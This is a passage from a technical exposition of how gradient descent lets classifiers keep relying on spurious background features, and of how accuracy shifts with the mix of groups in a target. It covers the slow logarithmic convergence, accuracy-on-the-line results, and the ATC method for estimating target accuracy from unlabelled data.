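The sum w_inv + w_sp is the score of every majority example, and the difference w_inv − w_sp is the score of every minority example, counted as positive when correct. Assume infinitely small steps, so that the training time t is the number of steps times the step size. The two scores then follow separate equations:

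- d(w_inv + w_sp)/dt = 2p·exp(−(w_inv + w_sp))
- d(w_inv − w_sp)/dt = 2(1 − p)·exp(−(w_inv − w_sp))

The first equation means that exp(w_inv + w_sp) grows at the constant rate 2p, starting from 1. The second works the same way with the rate 2(1 − p). Hence

w_inv + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt), w_inv − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The two groups therefore train independently, but at different speeds. At p = 0.9, the minority group needs nine times as long as the majority group to reach any given score. If s_maj and s_min stand for the majority and minority scores, w_inv is half their sum and w_sp is half their difference, so the relative weight is

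β = (s_maj − s_min) / (s_maj + s_min).

The table gives the values for p = 0.9.

| Training time t | Average loss | w_inv | w_sp | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

With the step size of 0.001 from the simulation, t = 100 already takes 100,000 steps.

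The spurious weight, w_sp, rises towards ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1.10 here, and levels off there. At that value, each majority example contributes a gradient only one ninth as large as a minority example's, but there are nine times as many majority examples, so the two groups cancel. Later training makes the shortcut less important only because the weight on the animal keeps growing. This differs slightly from the explanation that the corrective gradients are too small, because in the exact solution no gradient ever reduces w_sp.

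For large t, w_inv is close to ln t − 0.51, so halving β requires roughly squaring the training time. Training would have to continue until about t = 10⁴⁸ to reach β = 0.01.

β takes longer to fall when the correlation is stronger. At t = 10,000, β is 0.02 for p = 0.6, 0.13 for p = 0.9, and 0.30 for p = 0.99. With p = 0.99, β doesn't fall to 0.13 until about t = 400 million.

The logistic loss leads to similar equations, in which each score is added to its exponential:

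- (w_inv + w_sp) + exp(w_inv + w_sp) = 1 + 2pt
- (w_inv − w_sp) + exp(w_inv − w_sp) = 1 + 2(1 − p)t

At p = 0.9, β is then 0.28, 0.13 and 0.08 at the last three times in the table. The spurious weight falls slightly in this case, from a peak of about 1.14 to 1.10.

### Why the direction converges so slowly

The logarithm is not peculiar to four points. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for linearly separable data, a small enough step size and losses such as the exponential and the logistic, the weights behave as

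w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. Late in training, examples with high scores have almost no influence, so the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary. Its size shrinks like 1/t, and steps of size 1/t add up to ln t.

The max-margin part therefore outgrows the remainder only logarithmically. For almost all datasets, the distance between the direction of w(t) and the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, independently proved a somewhat weaker rate, with the squared distance shrinking like ln ln t / ln t. Their analysis also covers data that no linear classifier separates.

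In the four-point dataset, ŵ is (1, 0) for every p below 1. The correlation affects only the remainder, which approaches (−0.51, 1.10) for p = 0.9. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) generalizes this result, proving the same logarithmic growth and bounded remainder for an exponential loss that gives each example its own weight. Group frequencies act as such weights, since nine copies of an example add as much to the loss as one copy with a weight of nine.

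A tiny training loss is therefore poor evidence that the direction has settled. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between the 50th and 4,000th passes through the training data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last layer's weights only roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although the loss on those images more than doubled. These results match the linear theory, but the theory doesn't cover a whole network training at once.

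A tiny training loss doesn't show which skew causes a classifier to rely on the shortcut. When Puli and colleagues ran an experiment with added noise features, the final training loss was around 10⁻⁹ and the classifier still relied on the shortcut. They attribute this to the max-margin classifier itself. If they are right, further training would not help.

#### The role of the loss and the step size

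Convergence is slow because the gradients shrink, so larger steps can compensate. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that suitably large step sizes improve the rate from 1/ln t to ln t/√t for linear models with the exponential loss. Other known ways to speed up convergence include momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and step sizes that grow as the loss shrinks, according to *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026).

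On the four-point dataset, dividing the gradient by the current loss keeps the weights on the same path but makes w_inv grow by exactly 1 per unit of training time. β then reaches 0.01 at about t = 110 instead of 10⁴⁸. The choice of algorithm can also change where the path ends. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the widely used Adam algorithm, which adapts the step size for each weight, did not converge to the max-margin classifier.

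With squared loss, the reliance disappears much faster. This loss is smallest when every score equals its label, so the weights have a finite target. On the four-point dataset with B = 1, training on half the squared error gives

w_sp = ½·[exp(−2(1 − p)t) − exp(−2pt)].

At p = 0.9, squared loss gives a β of about 0.07 at t = 10 and about 10⁻⁹ at t = 100, while exponential loss still gives 0.26 at t = 100. A small minority group still slows training under squared loss, because the slower exponential decays at a rate of 2(1 − p).

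Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, found the same pattern in a richer model. They trained a linear classifier with squared loss on two overlapping clouds of points, using each example once. A point's cloud was a spurious feature that predicted its label for 90% of the examples. The classifier aligned almost perfectly first with the spurious feature and then with the true rule. In their solution, the two phases have time scales of about 0.12 and 20 for the settings they plotted. Whether statistical skew lasts therefore depends on the loss as well as the group frequencies.

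### Bounds for other easy-to-learn tasks

The general convergence rates do not say how the delay depends on p. Nagarajan and colleagues fill this gap with their Theorem 2, which covers any easy-to-learn task, provided the training set has no geometric skew. In its informal version,

Ω( ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t ) ≤ w_sp·B / |w_inv·x_inv| ≤ O( ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t ).

The middle term compares what the background and the animal contribute to an example's score, and equals β when x_inv is 1 or −1. The symbols Ω and O mean the bounds hold up to constant factors. Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and rise with p.

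The full version, Theorem 4, assumes continuous training from zero weights on the exponential loss, and that the invariant features have exactly the same distribution in the training set's majority and minority groups. Let M be the highest score that the max-margin classifier gives any training example, where scores are positive when the prediction is correct. The lower bound in Theorem 4 replaces both 1s inside the logarithm with c = 2(2M − 1)/B² and divides the result by M.

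The proof rests on the equation for the spurious weight:

dw_sp/dt = A(t)·B·[p·exp(−w_sp·B) − (1 − p)·exp(w_sp·B)].

Here A(t) is the average of exp(−y·w_inv·x_inv), which is the same for both groups by assumption. The bracket is positive when w_sp is below ln(p/(1 − p))/(2B) and negative when it is above, so if w_sp starts at zero, it can never cross that value. This limit and the growth of the weights on the invariant features, which is like ln t, together give the upper bound. For the lower bound, the proof shows that w_sp grows by at least a certain amount before A(t) becomes negligible.

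That amount is small, only 0.23 for the four-point dataset with B = 1 and p = 0.9, where the true limit is 1.10. The same equation gives the sharper result that w_sp·B approaches ½·ln(p/(1 − p)) in every dataset that satisfies the assumptions, whatever the shape of the invariant distribution. The factor A(t) also drives the growth of w_inv, which can grow without limit only if A(t) adds up to infinity over training. The spurious weight therefore has enough time to reach its balance point.

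Assuming identical distributions isolates the statistical skew, but random samples rarely satisfy this assumption, so some geometric skew is usually also present. Garg and colleagues therefore cite both skews as reasons to expect a nonzero spurious weight in their model.

#### Two corrections to the special cases

Theorem 5 covers the four-point dataset with B = 1 and the exponential loss. For t ≥ 1 it states

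ln[(1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p)] / ln(1 + 3t) ≤ β ≤ ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln(1 + 2t).

At p = 0.9 and t = 100, the bounds are 0.15 and 0.41, and the true value is 0.26. The proof omits a factor of one half from both weights, so as written it gives the limit of w_sp as 2.20 instead of 1.10. The missing factors cancel in β and do not affect the upper bound.

The step that derives the lower bound also has t where it should have t². With that corrected, the argument proves only the weaker bound ½·ln[(1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p)]/ln(1 + t), although the printed bound holds at every time in the table above.

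Theorem 6 covers the logistic loss for sufficiently large t. Its printed upper bound is ½·ln[(1 − p)/p]/ln(0.5t + 1), which is negative for every p above 0.5, while the lower bound is positive. The proof inverts a fraction when it divides one score equation by the other, so the logarithm should be ln[p/(1 − p)].

The corrected bound is still approximate. For p = 0.99 and t = 1,000,000 it gives 0.175, but the true β is 0.188. The proof assumes that w_inv eventually exceeds ln(0.5t + 1), but this assumption is false when p is above about 0.93. The 1/ln t rate and the dependence on p still hold after both corrections.

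These theorems concern linear classifiers. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on a task whose true rule is "exactly one of two inputs is on". No linear classifier can represent this rule, but the spurious feature is linear. In this analysis, the spurious feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. Learning the shortcut early can therefore do more harm in a network than in the linear model, where the shortcut's influence is slowly diluted.

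### Reliance without errors

The four-point classifier relies on the background at every finite time, but with B = 1 it still classifies all four points correctly. A minority example's score is ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t), which is positive as soon as training starts. Accuracy is therefore 100% at every p', even if the target consists entirely of cows on sand and camels on grass.

A larger background feature in the source can cause errors early in training. The first step gives β = (2p − 1)·B², which exceeds 1 at p = 0.9 when B is above about 1.12. The classifier then misclassifies the whole minority group until β falls below 1.

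If β is below 1, the model makes errors only on inputs that differ from the four points. For example, the background feature could be larger in the target than in the source, like a more vivid green or yellow. The model mislabels a minority example once this feature exceeds 1/β times its training size. For p = 0.9 and B = 1, that is about 3.8 times at t = 100, 7.9 times at t = 10,000 and 12 times at t = 1,000,000. The constraints on easy-to-learn tasks allow such a change because they fix the two background values only in the source. However, it is more than a subpopulation shift, because the distribution within each group changes.

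Reliance can also cause errors under a pure subpopulation shift when some invariant features lie close to the boundary. The running example has such features because x_inv is spread between 0.1 and 1. With unlimited data it has no geometric skew, so any errors come from unfinished training alone. The average distance of x_inv from zero is 0.55, so the first step moves the weights in the direction (0.55, 0.8) and β starts at about 1.45. Solving the training equations numerically for the exponential loss gives the following results over the course of training.

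| Training time t | β | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 12% |
| 300 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 860 | 0.10 | 0% |

The errors end when β falls to γ = 0.1. The spurious weight is still about 1.10 then and stays there. With a step size of 0.1, t = 860 corresponds to 8,600 steps, which ordinary training can reach.

If γ were zero, some animals would always lie below β and the errors would never disappear, but by t = 1,000,000 the minority error would be only about 0.9%. The logarithmic rate is therefore a poor guide to how long errors last. In the two-feature model, lasting reliance produces many errors only if training stops early or much of the data lies near the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the effect in neural networks by duplicating majority images, which changes the group frequencies without adding new points.

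## Theory: how accuracy changes with the mix of groups in the target

The relative weight β depends on the training data and how long training lasts. After training, β is fixed, and the classifier's accuracy on a target depends only on which examples the target contains.

### An average of two accuracies

Let A_maj be a classifier's accuracy on the majority group and A_min its accuracy on the minority group. If a share p' of the target belongs to the majority group, and the examples within each group have the same distribution as in the source, then

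target accuracy = p'·A_maj + (1 − p')·A_min.

This is a straight line in p', from A_min at p' = 0 to A_maj at p' = 1. Its lowest point is the worst-group accuracy, so no mix of the two groups can give a lower accuracy.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for a deep network as well as for a linear classifier, whatever causes the errors. It doesn't depend on any of the five constraints on easy-to-learn tasks. The classifier must stay the same, since retraining it for each target would change A_maj and A_min. If the classifier does better on one label than on the other, the ratio of labels within each group must also stay the same. If that ratio changes, the average has to run over all four combinations of animal and background.

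Anyone with source data labelled by class and group can therefore measure the two accuracies once and predict the accuracy for every p'. The small minority sample limits the precision of these predictions. Among 1,000 source examples with p = 0.9, about 100 belong to the minority group. If the classifier gets a third of them wrong, the measured minority error has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points. The prediction is then uncertain by about 2.4 points for p' = 0.5 and about 4.7 points for p' = 0.

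### Minority error in the two-feature model

The model of Garg and colleagues also gives values for the two accuracies. Take B = 1 and positive weights on both features. Both features then favour the correct label for every majority example, so all the errors lie in the minority group, at distances below β. Because the distances are uniform between γ and c,

minority error = (β − γ)/(c − γ),

with a value of 0 if β is below γ and 1 if β is above c.

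The classifier from the running example has β = 0.4, γ = 0.1 and c = 1, so its minority error is 0.3/0.9, or 33.3%. Its accuracy is 1 − (1 − p')/3, which falls by 3.3 percentage points for every 10-point drop in the majority group's share. In the country with drier pastures, where p' = 0.6, its accuracy is 86.7%. The table compares this classifier with others in the same model.

| β | Where the errors lie | Error in that group | Accuracy at p' = 0.9 | Accuracy at p' = 0.5 | Accuracy at p' = 0 |
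|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | nowhere | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | minority | 11.1% | 98.9% | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| 0.4 | minority | 33.3% | 96.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.7 | minority | 66.7% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 1 or more | minority | 100% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| −0.2 | majority | 11.1% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 100% |

When β is below γ, the classifier uses the background but loses no accuracy at any mix, because even the least clear animal outweighs the background. When β is above c, the background outweighs even the clearest animal, so the classifier gives the same answers as one that looks only at the background, and its accuracy equals p'.

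When the weight on the background is negative, the groups swap roles. Garg and colleagues point out that all the errors then fall in the majority group, so accuracy falls as p' rises. Ordinary training on a source with p above 0.5 rarely produces this result. In a sample of 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the nearest example has a 10% probability of belonging to the minority group. When it does, the max-margin classifier has a slightly negative β, but its magnitude is usually far below γ, so it causes no errors.

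The minority-error formula assumes that distances are uniformly distributed. For any distribution, the minority error is the fraction of minority examples at distances below β. If unclear animals were more common, with the density of distances falling linearly from its highest value at 0.1 to zero at 1, the classifier with β = 0.4 would misclassify 55.6% of the minority group instead of 33.3%. Its accuracy would still change linearly with p', but more steeply.

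### Changes within a group

If the distribution within a group changes, the line can predict accuracy poorly. Garg and colleagues consider a target in which the distances have an upper limit below c. Suppose the country with dry pastures is also dusty, which makes the animals' shapes less clear, so the distances run only from 0.1 to 0.7. With β = 0.4, the minority error rises to 0.3/0.6, or 50%, and the accuracy at p' = 0.6 is 80% instead of the predicted 86.7%. The dust doesn't change the accuracy on majority examples, because this classifier gets them right at any distance.

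If every target were equally dusty, their accuracies would still lie on a straight line, from 50% at p' = 0 to 100% at p' = 1, but measurements on the source would not reveal it. If the dust gets worse as p' falls, the accuracies no longer lie on a straight line. For example, if the upper limit is 1 at p' = 0.9, 0.7 at p' = 0.5 and 0.5 at p' = 0, the accuracies are 96.7%, 75% and 25%. A line through the first two points would predict about 48% at p' = 0. Treating dusty and clear pictures as separate groups would restore the identity, but it would require knowing the share of each.

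### What source accuracy leaves open

Often only the overall source accuracy is known. The source error is p times the majority error plus 1 − p times the minority error, and neither term can be negative. Hence

minority error ≤ source error / (1 − p).

A source accuracy of 96.7% with p = 0.9 allows any minority error rate from 0 to 33.3%. The running classifier is the worst case, because all its errors lie in the minority group. In the best case for the minority, all the errors lie in the majority group, whose error rate is then 3.7%. Accuracy on a target with equal groups can therefore be anywhere from 83.3% to 98.1%.

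The bound is uninformative once the source error reaches 1 − p. On Waterbirds, where p = 0.95, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3%, which limits the error on the two minority combinations together to 54%. For waterbirds on land alone, which make up 1.2% of the training set, the limit is above 100%, so we can infer very little about a very small group from a high average accuracy.

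### A line across classifiers

Researchers often compare many classifiers on one source and one target by plotting each classifier's target accuracy against its source accuracy. In many such plots the points lie close to a rising straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. This line differs from the one in p', which describes a single classifier on many targets.

The two-feature model predicts a line of this kind. For classifiers whose errors all lie in the minority group, the source error is (1 − p) times the minority error and the target error is (1 − p') times the minority error, so

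target error = source error · (1 − p')/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9 and p' = 0.5, the factor is 5, so classifiers with source accuracies of 99%, 98% and 95% have target accuracies of 95%, 90% and 75%. The line ends at a source accuracy of 90% and a target accuracy of 50%, where the classifier gets the whole minority group wrong. Classifiers with a negative β lie on a flatter line, on which the target error is p'/p ≈ 0.56 times the source error. The two lines meet where both accuracies are 100%.

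Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, proposed an earlier model with two groups to show how a straight line can arise. They had collected a new test set for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy on it was close to a linear function of the original accuracy, with a slope of 1.62. In their model, each classifier's error on a hard group is κ times its error on an easy group, with the same κ for every classifier. If the hard group's share rises from h to h', all the errors grow by the factor

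(1 − h' + κh') / (1 − h + κh).

With κ = 10, increasing the hard group's share from 10% to 23% is enough to produce a slope of about 1.62. As κ grows, the factor approaches h'/h, the two-feature result for classifiers without majority errors. The last equation in the paper's derivation drops a constant and so makes the two accuracies proportional, when in fact the two errors are. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation of their results.

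### Curves and reversals

Without a constant ratio between the group errors, the points need not form a straight line through the corner where both accuracies are 100%. As long as p and p' differ, the two overall accuracies determine the two group accuracies, and vice versa, through linear equations. The plot of target against source accuracy is therefore straight exactly when the plot of minority against majority accuracy is straight. Take three hypothetical classifiers:

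| Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Source accuracy (p = 0.9) | Target accuracy (p' = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 74.0% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 30% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |

Target accuracy rises by 1 point per point of source accuracy between the first two classifiers, and by 2.3 points between the last two. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) used the same two mixes in *Accuracy on the Curve* and found curves rather than lines across 500 trained models. The arithmetic does not require a curve. As Liang and colleagues point out, choosing at random between two classifiers for each example would give group accuracies on the straight line between theirs.

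The same equations show when the relation reverses, so that the classifier with the higher source accuracy has the lower target accuracy. Suppose one classifier does better than another by G points on the majority group and worse by L points on the minority group. It is ahead on the source and behind on the target if

p'/(1 − p') < L/G < p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9 and p' = 0.5, L/G must lie between 1 and 9. A classifier that gains 1 point on the majority group and loses 2 on the minority group gains 0.7 points on the source and loses 0.5 on the target.

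In the two-feature model, source accuracy can rise while target accuracy falls when the classifiers being compared are on different lines. Changing β from −0.2 to 0.4, for example, raises source accuracy from 90% to 96.7% and lowers target accuracy from 94.4% to 83.3%. This cannot happen between two classifiers with positive β, because neither makes any errors on the majority. For such classifiers, higher source accuracy always goes with equal or higher target accuracy when p' is below 1, even though they all rely on the shortcut. A rising trend therefore does not show that the shortcut is harmless.

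#### How the choice of target can hide a reversal

A reversal is easy to produce if the invariant feature need not be fully predictive. Suppose a fifth of the animals are completely hidden from view. A classifier that guesses at random on those pictures and is right on the rest has an accuracy of 90% on both groups. A classifier that instead uses the background for the hidden animals gets 100% of the majority group and 80% of the minority group right. At p = 0.9, its source accuracy is 98%, against 90% for the classifier that guesses. On a target with p' = 0.6, it is still more accurate, at 92% against 90%. With p' = 0.3, its accuracy is only 86%, so the classifier with the higher source accuracy has the lower target accuracy.

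So a benchmark with p' = 0.6 would make the shortcut look beneficial. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this defect. They say accuracy on the line appears in these benchmarks because the targets do not include harmful changes in spurious correlation.

Averaging over the whole target can also hide a subset on which accuracy falls as source accuracy rises. If an increase in source accuracy comes with a loss of 0.5 points on 60% of the target and a gain of 1 point on the other 40%, overall target accuracy still rises by 0.1 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for such subsets and found some that made up more than half of the target data.

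### Ordered classifiers and similar shifts

The two-group models assume a particular relation between the group errors. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive approximate lines from two conditions, without assuming groups.

The classifiers must be ordered, meaning that a more accurate classifier correctly labels every source example that a less accurate one does. For any three classifiers, each pattern of right and wrong answers, such as "only the best one is right", must also have similar probabilities in the source and target. If a pattern has probability P in the source, its probability in the target must lie between (1 − δ₁)P − ν₁ and (1 + δ₂)P + ν₂. The patterns "all three right" and "all three wrong" are exempt, because changes in their probabilities move all three accuracies by the same amount.

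For ordered classifiers, the difference in source accuracy between two of them is the probability of the examples that only the better one gets right. In the target, leaving aside the small terms ν₁ and ν₂, this probability changes by a factor between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂. Each step in source accuracy therefore comes with a roughly proportional step in target accuracy. If the three source accuracies are μ₁ < μ₂ < μ₃, the middle point lies within a vertical distance of

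(δ₁ + δ₂)·(μ₂ − μ₁)(μ₃ − μ₂)/(μ₃ − μ₁)

from the line through the other two, again without the small terms.

Mania and Sra estimated the constants from 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and ImageNetV2, a later replication of its test set. They obtained δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. For source accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the full bound is 5.5 percentage points, and a better placed line halves it. Real classifiers are only approximately ordered. The less accurate classifier was right and the better one wrong on fewer than 5% of the images for 76% of the pairs, and on fewer than 9% for every pair. Allowing such disagreement on 5% of images raises the bound to 8.4 points, or 4.2 for the better placed line.

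Neither condition is enough alone. Without a limit on the shift, ordered classifiers with source accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can have target accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%. If classifiers with the same source accuracies instead make their errors independently, a shift as small as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 can give them target accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which reverses the order of the first two.

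#### The two-feature model as a special case

Two-feature classifiers with positive β are perfectly ordered, because a classifier with a smaller β correctly classifies every example that one with a larger β does. They differ only on minority examples, whose frequency rises fivefold between p = 0.9 and p' = 0.5, so every relevant probability is exactly five times as large in the target. This corresponds to δ₂ = 4 and δ₁ = −4 (the proof still works with a negative δ₁). Their sum is zero, so the points lie exactly on a line.

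Mania and Sra summarise their result as a linear trend that must occur unless the shift is large. In this example the shift is large, yet the line is exact because every example on which the classifiers differ changes in frequency by the same factor. If the classifiers also differ on majority examples, whose frequency is multiplied by 0.56, then δ₁ + δ₂ is 4.44. For source accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the bound then allows a deviation of 22 points from the line, enough for a pronounced curve.

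A shift can reverse the ranking of two classifiers only if the less accurate one gets some examples right that the more accurate one gets wrong. Apart from the small terms, ordered classifiers have no such examples, so their ranking cannot reverse. Mania and Sra leave open why real classifiers are as similar as they are.

Comparisons with measured trends are complicated because many researchers plot accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. For the 66 ImageNet classifiers, switching to a probit scale raised the share of variance that a straight line explains from 98.8% to 99.8%, while a line with one bend on ordinary axes explained 99.7%. The two-feature line curves on a probit scale. With a factor of 5, its slope is about 1.4 between source accuracies of 99% and 95%, and about 1.8 between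 95% and 91%.

### Reversal through memorized label noise

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies a reversal that arises when the distribution of the inputs themselves changes, rather than the mix of groups. In its model, a few signal features perfectly determine the correct label, and many nuisance features are irrelevant to it. The target adds a random shift to the nuisance features and leaves the signal features alone, so target accuracy is no longer a weighted average of two fixed accuracies.

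Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that puts weight on k nuisance features and meets three conditions:

- Each of these weights has an absolute size between τ and M.
- The average shift works against the weights. It lowers the score by at least a fraction a of their total absolute size, and therefore by at least τ·a·k.
- No positive score is larger than τ·a·k, so the average shift is enough to cancel it.

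Let C be the largest positive score and σ a measure of the shift's spread in each feature. An example with a positive score then ends up on the negative side with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−k·(τa − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

With τ = M = σ = 1, a = 0.5 and C/k = 0.2, this is 68% for 25 nuisance features and 99% for 100. The third condition is strict, but a corollary relaxes it to require low scores for only a fraction of the examples.

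Label noise can make k large. A classifier that fits mislabelled training examples has to memorize them, and it can use the nuisance features to do so. A larger training set contains more mislabelled examples, so the classifier puts weight on more nuisance features. The additional data then raise source accuracy but lower target accuracy. The theorem takes the trained classifier as given, and Sanyal and colleagues leave deriving rates for particular training algorithms to future work.

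In their experiments on two image datasets, a spurious correlation without label noise did not reverse the relation. On the satellite images, the relation also stayed positive when the networks had not fitted all the noisy labels. Easy-to-learn tasks have no label noise, so the relation cannot reverse in this way. The noise coordinates that Puli and colleagues added to the four-point dataset also allow memorization. But that noise has the same distribution in source and target, so errors are more common in the target only because the minority group is more common there.

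## Theory: estimating target accuracy without labels

Anyone who knows a target's mix of groups and a classifier's accuracy on each group can calculate the classifier's accuracy on the target. In practice, people often know neither and have only labelled source data and unlabelled target photographs. Garg and colleagues proved that such data are not enough to determine the target accuracy without assumptions about the shift.

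### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose two possible targets contain the same photographs, but some of the photographs are more likely to show cows in the first target than in the second. A classifier that answers "camel" for those photographs, and "cow" for any that are less likely to show cows in the first target, makes more errors on the first target than on the second. The unlabelled data are identical, so no method can use them to determine which error rate is correct.

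Garg and colleagues conclude that one can identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target only if the available data and assumptions determine the probability of each label for every target input. These probabilities also determine the best possible classifier for the target, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding that classifier.

Their example has one feature and two classes. In the source, each class forms a normal distribution around its own mean. The target contains the same two bell curves in different proportions. Let the means be −1 for class 0 and +1 for class 1, with equal shares in the source and 80% of the target in the lower curve. Two kinds of shift fit these data:

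- Under label shift, class 0 has become more common, but each class has the same distribution of inputs as before. An example at x = 0 now belongs to class 1 with a probability of 20%.
- Under covariate shift, only the frequencies of the inputs have changed, and each input has the same label probabilities as before. An example at x = 0 still belongs to class 1 with a probability of 50%.

A classifier that predicts class 1 when x > 1 has a target error of 11.8% under label shift and 22.8% under covariate shift. No method that estimates target error without labels can be correct for both shifts.

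The two errors are both 15.9% when the classifier's boundary is at x = 0. Garg and colleagues state that the errors differ for every classifier, but their derivation has a sign mistake. The impossibility result still holds because it requires only one classifier whose two possible errors differ.

A few target labels may not be enough either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies classifiers that output a set of possible labels. For a small tolerance ε, it constructs two targets with identical inputs and proves that procedures of a certain type fail on one of them at least a quarter of the time, unless they see on the order of 1/ε² labelled target examples.

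### Why the toy model escapes

In the two-feature model, the sign of x_inv determines the label in the source and in every target. The probability of a label given the input is therefore always the same, so a shift from p to p' is a covariate shift. Because p is below 1, the source contains every kind of picture that can occur in the target. Together, these two facts are enough to determine the target accuracy of any classifier.

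If p were 1, the background would fit the source labels as well as the animal does. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example of this ambiguity, where no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data is enough to tell which of two features determines the target labels.

If someone has recorded the background of every picture, we can estimate target accuracy directly. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) assumes that the error rate for each combination of label and recorded group is the same in source and target. We can then measure these error rates on the source, observe the share of each group in the target, and estimate the share of each label within each group from unlabelled target data. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) develops estimators for a similar problem, motivated by spurious correlations.

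### Average Thresholded Confidence

The method of Garg and colleagues, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), does not need any record of the groups. It uses the classifier's confidence, the probability the classifier assigns to its own answer. In the toy model, this is 1/(1 + exp(−|h(x)|)), so it is 50% on the boundary and rises with the size of the score. ATC has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error on labelled source examples that were not used for training.
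2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of these examples with confidence below t equals the error.
3. Estimate the target error as the share of unlabelled target examples with confidence below t.

The source examples must be held out from the classifier's training set. The classifier in the running example makes no errors on its training set, so a threshold chosen on that set would flag nothing, and ATC would predict 100% accuracy on every target. Garg and colleagues also tried negative entropy in place of confidence. With two classes, both scores rank the examples in the same order, so the choice makes no difference here.

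#### The threshold for the running classifier

The classifier in the running example, with weights (2, 0.8), misclassifies minority examples at distances below 0.4. These make up a third of the minority group and 3.3% of all source examples, so ATC flags the 3.3% of source examples with the lowest confidence.

A minority example at distance x has a score of size |2x − 0.8|, which is smallest at x = 0.4. ATC therefore flags the minority examples between x = 0.25 and x = 0.55, which make up the required third of the group. At both ends of this interval the score has size 0.3, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.574. Every majority example has a score of size at least 1 and a confidence of at least 0.731, so ATC flags none of them.

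The classifier is right on half of the flagged examples, those between 0.4 and 0.55. ATC also fails to flag the classifier's errors between 0.1 and 0.25, where the background outweighs the animal by enough to make the classifier fairly confident. ATC is therefore a poor guide to which examples are wrong, but it flags as many correct examples as it misses errors, so its estimate of the total error is unaffected. If the minority group's share of the target is 1 − p', the true error and the estimate are both (1 − p')/3, so ATC's estimate is exact at every p'.

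#### The proof

The general result covers every linear classifier without an offset that has a positive weight on the animal. Suppose the weight on the background is also positive, so all the errors are in the minority group. The least confident majority examples, at distance γ, have a score of w_inv·γ + w_sp. A misclassified minority example has a score of size w_sp − w_inv·x, which is always smaller than that. A threshold high enough to flag any majority example would also flag every misclassified minority example, so the flagged examples would outnumber the errors. The threshold must therefore be low enough that ATC flags only minority examples.

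The source has as many flagged examples as errors, and all of them are in the minority group, so the flagged share of that group equals its error rate. Changing p to p' alters neither the share nor the error rate, so the estimate remains correct. If the weight on the background is negative, the same argument applies with the groups swapped.

The argument holds whether or not the distances are uniformly distributed, as long as their distribution within each group stays the same. It also requires a positive weight on the animal. A classifier with weights (−2, 0.8) misclassifies every minority example with confidence above the threshold. For a target with p' = 0, ATC would therefore predict 100% accuracy when the true accuracy is zero.

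Garg and colleagues also extend the result to changes in the proportion of cows to camels. This extension depends on the classifier having no offset, so that it treats the two animals symmetrically. With an offset of 0.2, the running classifier would misclassify 22.2% of cows on sand and 44.4% of camels on grass, while ATC would flag 33.3% of each group. ATC's error estimate would be correct for a target with equal numbers of both animals but too low for one with more camels. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes a separate threshold for each predicted class, but in this example that would still flag 33.3% of each group.

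#### How much source data it takes

The theorem also has a version for finite samples. With n held-out source examples and an unlimited supply of unlabelled target data, it states that the estimate differs from the true target error by at most

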